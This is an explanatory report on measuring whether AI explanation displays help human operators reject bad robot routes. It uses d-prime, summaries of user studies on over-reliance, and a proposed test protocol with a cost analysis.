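The hit rate is the share of bad routes that operators reject, and the false-alarm rate is the share of good routes that they reject. Signal detection theory combines the two in an index called d-prime:

d′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

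Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.1) is about −1.28. The theory assumes that every route arouses some suspicion, that bad routes arouse more on average, and that the operator rejects a route when suspicion passes a threshold. As *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains, d′ is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, so an operator with a d′ of 0 can't tell good routes from bad ones.

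- Route only: −0.25 + 1.28 = 1.03
- Useful display: 0.67 + 1.28 = 1.95
- Persuasive display: −0.84 + 1.96 = 1.12

With the persuasive display, operators accept 94 routes instead of 84, but they are hardly better at telling good routes from bad ones. They are mainly more reluctant to reject any route, and they accept 16 bad routes instead of 12.

They still make more correct decisions, 82 instead of 80, because most of the routes are good. Someone who accepted every route without looking would get 80 right. If half the routes were bad, their accuracy would fall from 65% to 59% at the same hit and false-alarm rates. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) makes the general point that taking more advice helps when the AI is more accurate than the person, and can hurt when the person is more accurate.

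An operator who rejects all 20 bad routes has a hit rate of 1, which makes d′ infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of bad routes, which gives 20.5/21, or 0.976. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) applies this correction to both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate when measuring how well people tell AI teammates from human ones.

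### Explanations that made people accept wrong advice

Real displays often resemble the persuasive one. Many early studies reported that explanations made people more accurate, but *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that the AI in those studies was far more accurate than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, people with the AI 75%, and the AI alone 87%. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often would have raised their scores.

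Bansal and colleagues therefore used AI systems about as accurate as their participants. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law-school admission test. The AI's help made people more accurate. On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and 89% when they saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, while the AI alone scored 84%. Adding highlighted words as an explanation did not significantly improve people's scores (88%).

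For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. But for book reviews, people who saw the explanation did slightly better when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could easily see its mistakes.

The researchers also tried a display that argued for the second-best answer when the AI's confidence was low. People agreed less with the AI's low-confidence recommendations, but their final accuracy didn't improve significantly, possibly because they still had to find the right answer themselves. Similarly, rejecting route A helps the robot's operator only if the operator can find a better route.

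Later studies found similar effects with language models. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites work by Si and colleagues (2024) in which people who read ChatGPT's explanations were less accurate when its answers were wrong. In the most detailed recent test, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), Mishra, Holstein and colleagues asked 240 people whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced. A language model gave a verdict on each car, and the researchers chose the cars so that it was right 75% of the time. Some participants also saw a written explanation, separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical data, or both.

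| Display | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 68% | 44% | 61.8% | 0.3 |
| With separate verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63.1% | 0.2 |
| With explanation | 72% | 40% | 63.9% | 0.3 |
| With both | 77% | 35% | 66.9% | 0.4 |

The d′ values in the last column are approximate because they are calculated from each group's pooled percentages. They differ little, although the share of correct decisions rises by five percentage points from the first row to the last. Every group would have done better by accepting all the advice, which would have given 75% correct decisions.

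For cars where the separate verdicts agreed, participants who saw them rejected 25% of the wrong advice, compared with 37.5% for those who didn't. When the verdicts conflicted, showing them made almost no difference, perhaps because nobody had told participants what a conflict meant. The model was right equally often in both cases, so agreement was no sign of correctness. Both verdicts also came from the same model, which could make the same mistake in each. The robot's screen could mislead users in the same way if it showed two green ticks, one for travel time and one for collisions, that both relied on the same old map.

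### Displays that helped people reject bad outputs

Information seems to help users judge an output mainly when they can use it to check that output. Mishra and colleagues point out that their explanations described how the system reached its verdict but added no evidence about the car. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites a study in which explanations raised trust in both right and wrong answers, while clickable sources helped people accept the right ones and reject the wrong ones. It also cites research that found explanations prevent over-reliance only when they make checking the output easier or more worthwhile than trusting it.

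The robot study by Sukkerd and colleagues fits this pattern because participants could compare each alternative route with their own price list. The participants' estimated accuracy implies that d′ rose from about 0.3 to 1.9.

*Show me the evidence* (2026) sorts remedies for over-reliance into those that get people to consider the evidence for themselves and those that help them understand the system and its reliability. Cognitive forcing, which belongs to the first group, makes people do some work before they can accept advice, such as giving their own answer first. According to Mishra and colleagues, it reduces over-reliance but takes more effort.

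They also cite studies in which people were better at telling good advice from bad after seeing how likely the advice was to be correct. But the confidence labels discussed earlier didn't produce this improvement, so designers shouldn't assume that showing a percentage will help.

A display can also reveal faults that are hard to see when a system behaves well. In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2026) rebuilt a car's planner so that it chose its path using only named concepts, such as "Approaching stopped vehicle", and showed the safety driver a percentage for each. The car kept braking beside a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. The display indicated a stopped vehicle, but there wasn't one. The car still braked there after the team removed the cone. The planner had wrongly detected a vehicle, so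 the fault was in the problem context.

In another test, the car stopped reliably for a cyclist, so its behavior gave no sign of a problem, but the display put "Close to cyclist" below 1%. The driver noticed this and began engaging the self-driving mode at lower speeds. The team later found that the planner received no information about cyclists and that an emergency backup had been stopping the car.

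The researchers replayed the test-track situations online to nine experts and 30 other people. After seeing the explanations, eight of the experts and 27 of the others had a better idea of why the car had acted as it did. But in these situations the display had already corrected a real driver, so participants who simply believed it would also have improved. Replays with a misleading display would show whether people could tell that it was wrong.

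### Why ratings are not enough

Operators might well give the persuasive display the highest rating for trust, since they would reject only six of its 100 routes. A trust rating doesn't show whether they trusted the right routes, and satisfaction ratings have the same weakness. On Bansal and colleagues' logic questions, 63% of people who saw explanations written by experts, with a second answer when the AI's confidence was low, said its help was useful, compared with 45% of those who saw only its confidence. The two groups' accuracy didn't differ significantly (*p* = 0.87).

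Higher ratings sometimes do accompany better performance. Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, gave 286 people one of seven kinds of explanation or none. People who rated the system as more explainable also trusted it more and scored higher. But participants filled in the questionnaire at the end, after seeing the correct answer to every question and their running score, so a good score may have led them to rate the explanations more generously. The explanations did not change how often people followed the advice.

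People can also feel that they understand a system when they don't. Operators' ratings of their own understanding measure that feeling, so a designer who wants to know what operators understand has to ask them questions with right and wrong answers.

### What users need to know, and how to ask

In *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations*, Sanneman and Shah (2022) base both the display and the test questions on what users need to know to do their job. The designer identifies this information at three levels much like those of the SAT model, except that the third also covers what the system would do in other circumstances.

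For the robot, the questions might be:

1. Which route has the robot chosen, and how old is its obstacle reading?
2. Which concerns counted against route B?
3. How much would a minute have to count before the robot switched to B?

Situation-awareness probes can show why operators miss bad routes. The tester pauses the task at unpredictable moments, hides the screen, asks the operator questions, and compares the answers with the facts. An operator who answers the question about the date wrongly may have overlooked it. If they know the date but still accept the route, they may not realise what the date implies.

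In their earlier paper on reward functions, Sanneman and Shah propose scores for how well people understand a system's priorities. One score takes the features and rankings that appear in both the robot's priorities and the person's account of them, and divides their number by the number that appear in either. Suppose a robot's weights rank collisions above private rooms, private rooms above time, and collisions above time. An operator thinks it uses collisions, time and motor noise, in that order. The two lists share two features and one ranking out of nine distinct items, so the score is 3/9. The rankings depend on the units, such as minutes for time, so the test has to state the units.

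Another test asks the operator to draw the route the robot would consider best. The score is the drawn route's reward divided by the best route's reward. This fails when every reward is negative. If route A's reward is −13 and route B's is −15, an operator who wrongly draws B scores 1.15, which is higher than the score of 1 for correctly drawing A. Adding 20 points for completing the delivery changes the rewards to 7 and 5, and the score to 0.71. Adding 100 points instead would make the score 0.98 for the same mistake, so testers should compare scores only when the tasks and points are the same.

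A user can understand a robot's priorities without noticing that they are wrong. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) describes a study in which Sanneman and Shah found two factors behind measures of how well a system's reward function matches people's goals, which they called feature alignment and policy alignment. A test should therefore cover both the list of priorities and the resulting behaviour, since even the practitioners in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* often couldn't infer the behaviour from the priorities.

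Three other measures are cheap to add:

- **Confidence scored against correctness:** The operator states how likely it is that a route is good, and the tester squares the error. Someone who is 90% sure of a bad route gets 0.81, while someone who is 60% sure gets 0.36. Lower is better, so confidence in bad routes is costly.
- **Prediction:** The operator predicts the system's choice in a new situation. In Kenny and colleagues' study, people whose explanations of the car's behaviour improved also predicted it better. But an operator may correctly predict that the robot will take route A without noticing that A is too slow for a blood sample. Bansal and colleagues warn that such substitute tasks can give misleading results.
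- **Decision time:** Route B saves four minutes, so a display that takes five minutes to read is no help in choosing it.

### A test protocol

The test should include each kind of fault that the display is supposed to reveal. For the robot, the 20 bad routes could contain five of each of these:

| Fault | What the tester plants |
|---|---|
| Wrong goal | The robot uses its printer-paper weights for a blood sample |
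| Wrong context | Somebody has cleared route B, but the map still shows obstacles |
| Wrong calculation | The planner misses a route that is as fast as B and as quiet as A |
| Wrong display | The screen shows 1 per minute, but the planner uses 3 and chooses B |

After rejecting a route, operators should say what is wrong with it, because each fault needs a different repair. Some good routes should also look odd, such as a long detour around a corridor that really is closed. Otherwise operators can do well by rejecting anything unusual. The test should give them the same ways to check facts as they have at work, such as phoning the building manager, and no more time than usual. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists too little viewing time as one reason people miss signs of trouble.

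The tester should randomly assign operators to see the route alone, the new display, or a placebo of similar length that contains nothing useful ("The planner compared the available routes and selected this one"). Mishra and colleagues cite research in which such empty explanations raised trust. If operators judge routes no better with the new display than with the placebo, the new display's content isn't helping.

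The participants should be people who will do the job, both experienced and new. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with online participants on tutoring decisions. Among participants who saw only the AI's label, tutors answered wrongly 66% of the time when the label was wrong, compared with 75.5% for online participants. Among those who saw written reasoning without highlighting, the two groups didn't differ significantly. Any payment should reward careful checking. Bansal and colleagues paid a bonus for exceeding 90% accuracy on the reviews, which nobody could earn by copying the AI because it was right only 84% of the time.

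A d′ estimated from one operator's 100 decisions has a margin of error of about 0.7 either way. If operators' true d′ also varies with a standard deviation of 0.5, the test needs about 24 people per display for an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of 0.5. A team with fewer operators could have each person use every display, in random order and with different routes.

Planting faults in 20% of the routes gives enough bad routes to measure how often operators catch them, but real faults are probably rarer, and people tend to miss rare problems more often. A second, longer session should therefore use a realistic rate, and operators shouldn't know the rate in either session.

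The designer should decide before the test what result would justify deployment. A reasonable minimum is that d′ is clearly higher than with the route alone and with the placebo, and that operators accept fewer bad routes without missing more of any serious kind of fault. The display should also lower the total cost of mistakes at the real fault rate. Suppose 2% of 2,000 routes are bad, and operators keep the hit and false-alarm rates from the first example:

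| | Bad routes accepted | Good routes rejected | Cost if a bad route counts 3 | Cost if a bad route counts 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route only | 24 | 196 | 268 | 916 |
| Useful display | 10 | 196 | 226 | 496 |
| Persuasive display | 32 | 49 | 145 | 1,009 |
| No operator | 40 | 0 | 120 | 1,200 |

If accepting a bad route is 30 times as harmful as rejecting a good one, the useful display is clearly the best choice, and the persuasive one is worse than showing the route alone. If it is only three times as harmful, letting the robot drive without asking anyone does the least harm. Even with the useful display, an operator's checks are worthwhile only when accepting a bad route is more than about 6.5 times as harmful as rejecting a good one, not counting the operator's time.
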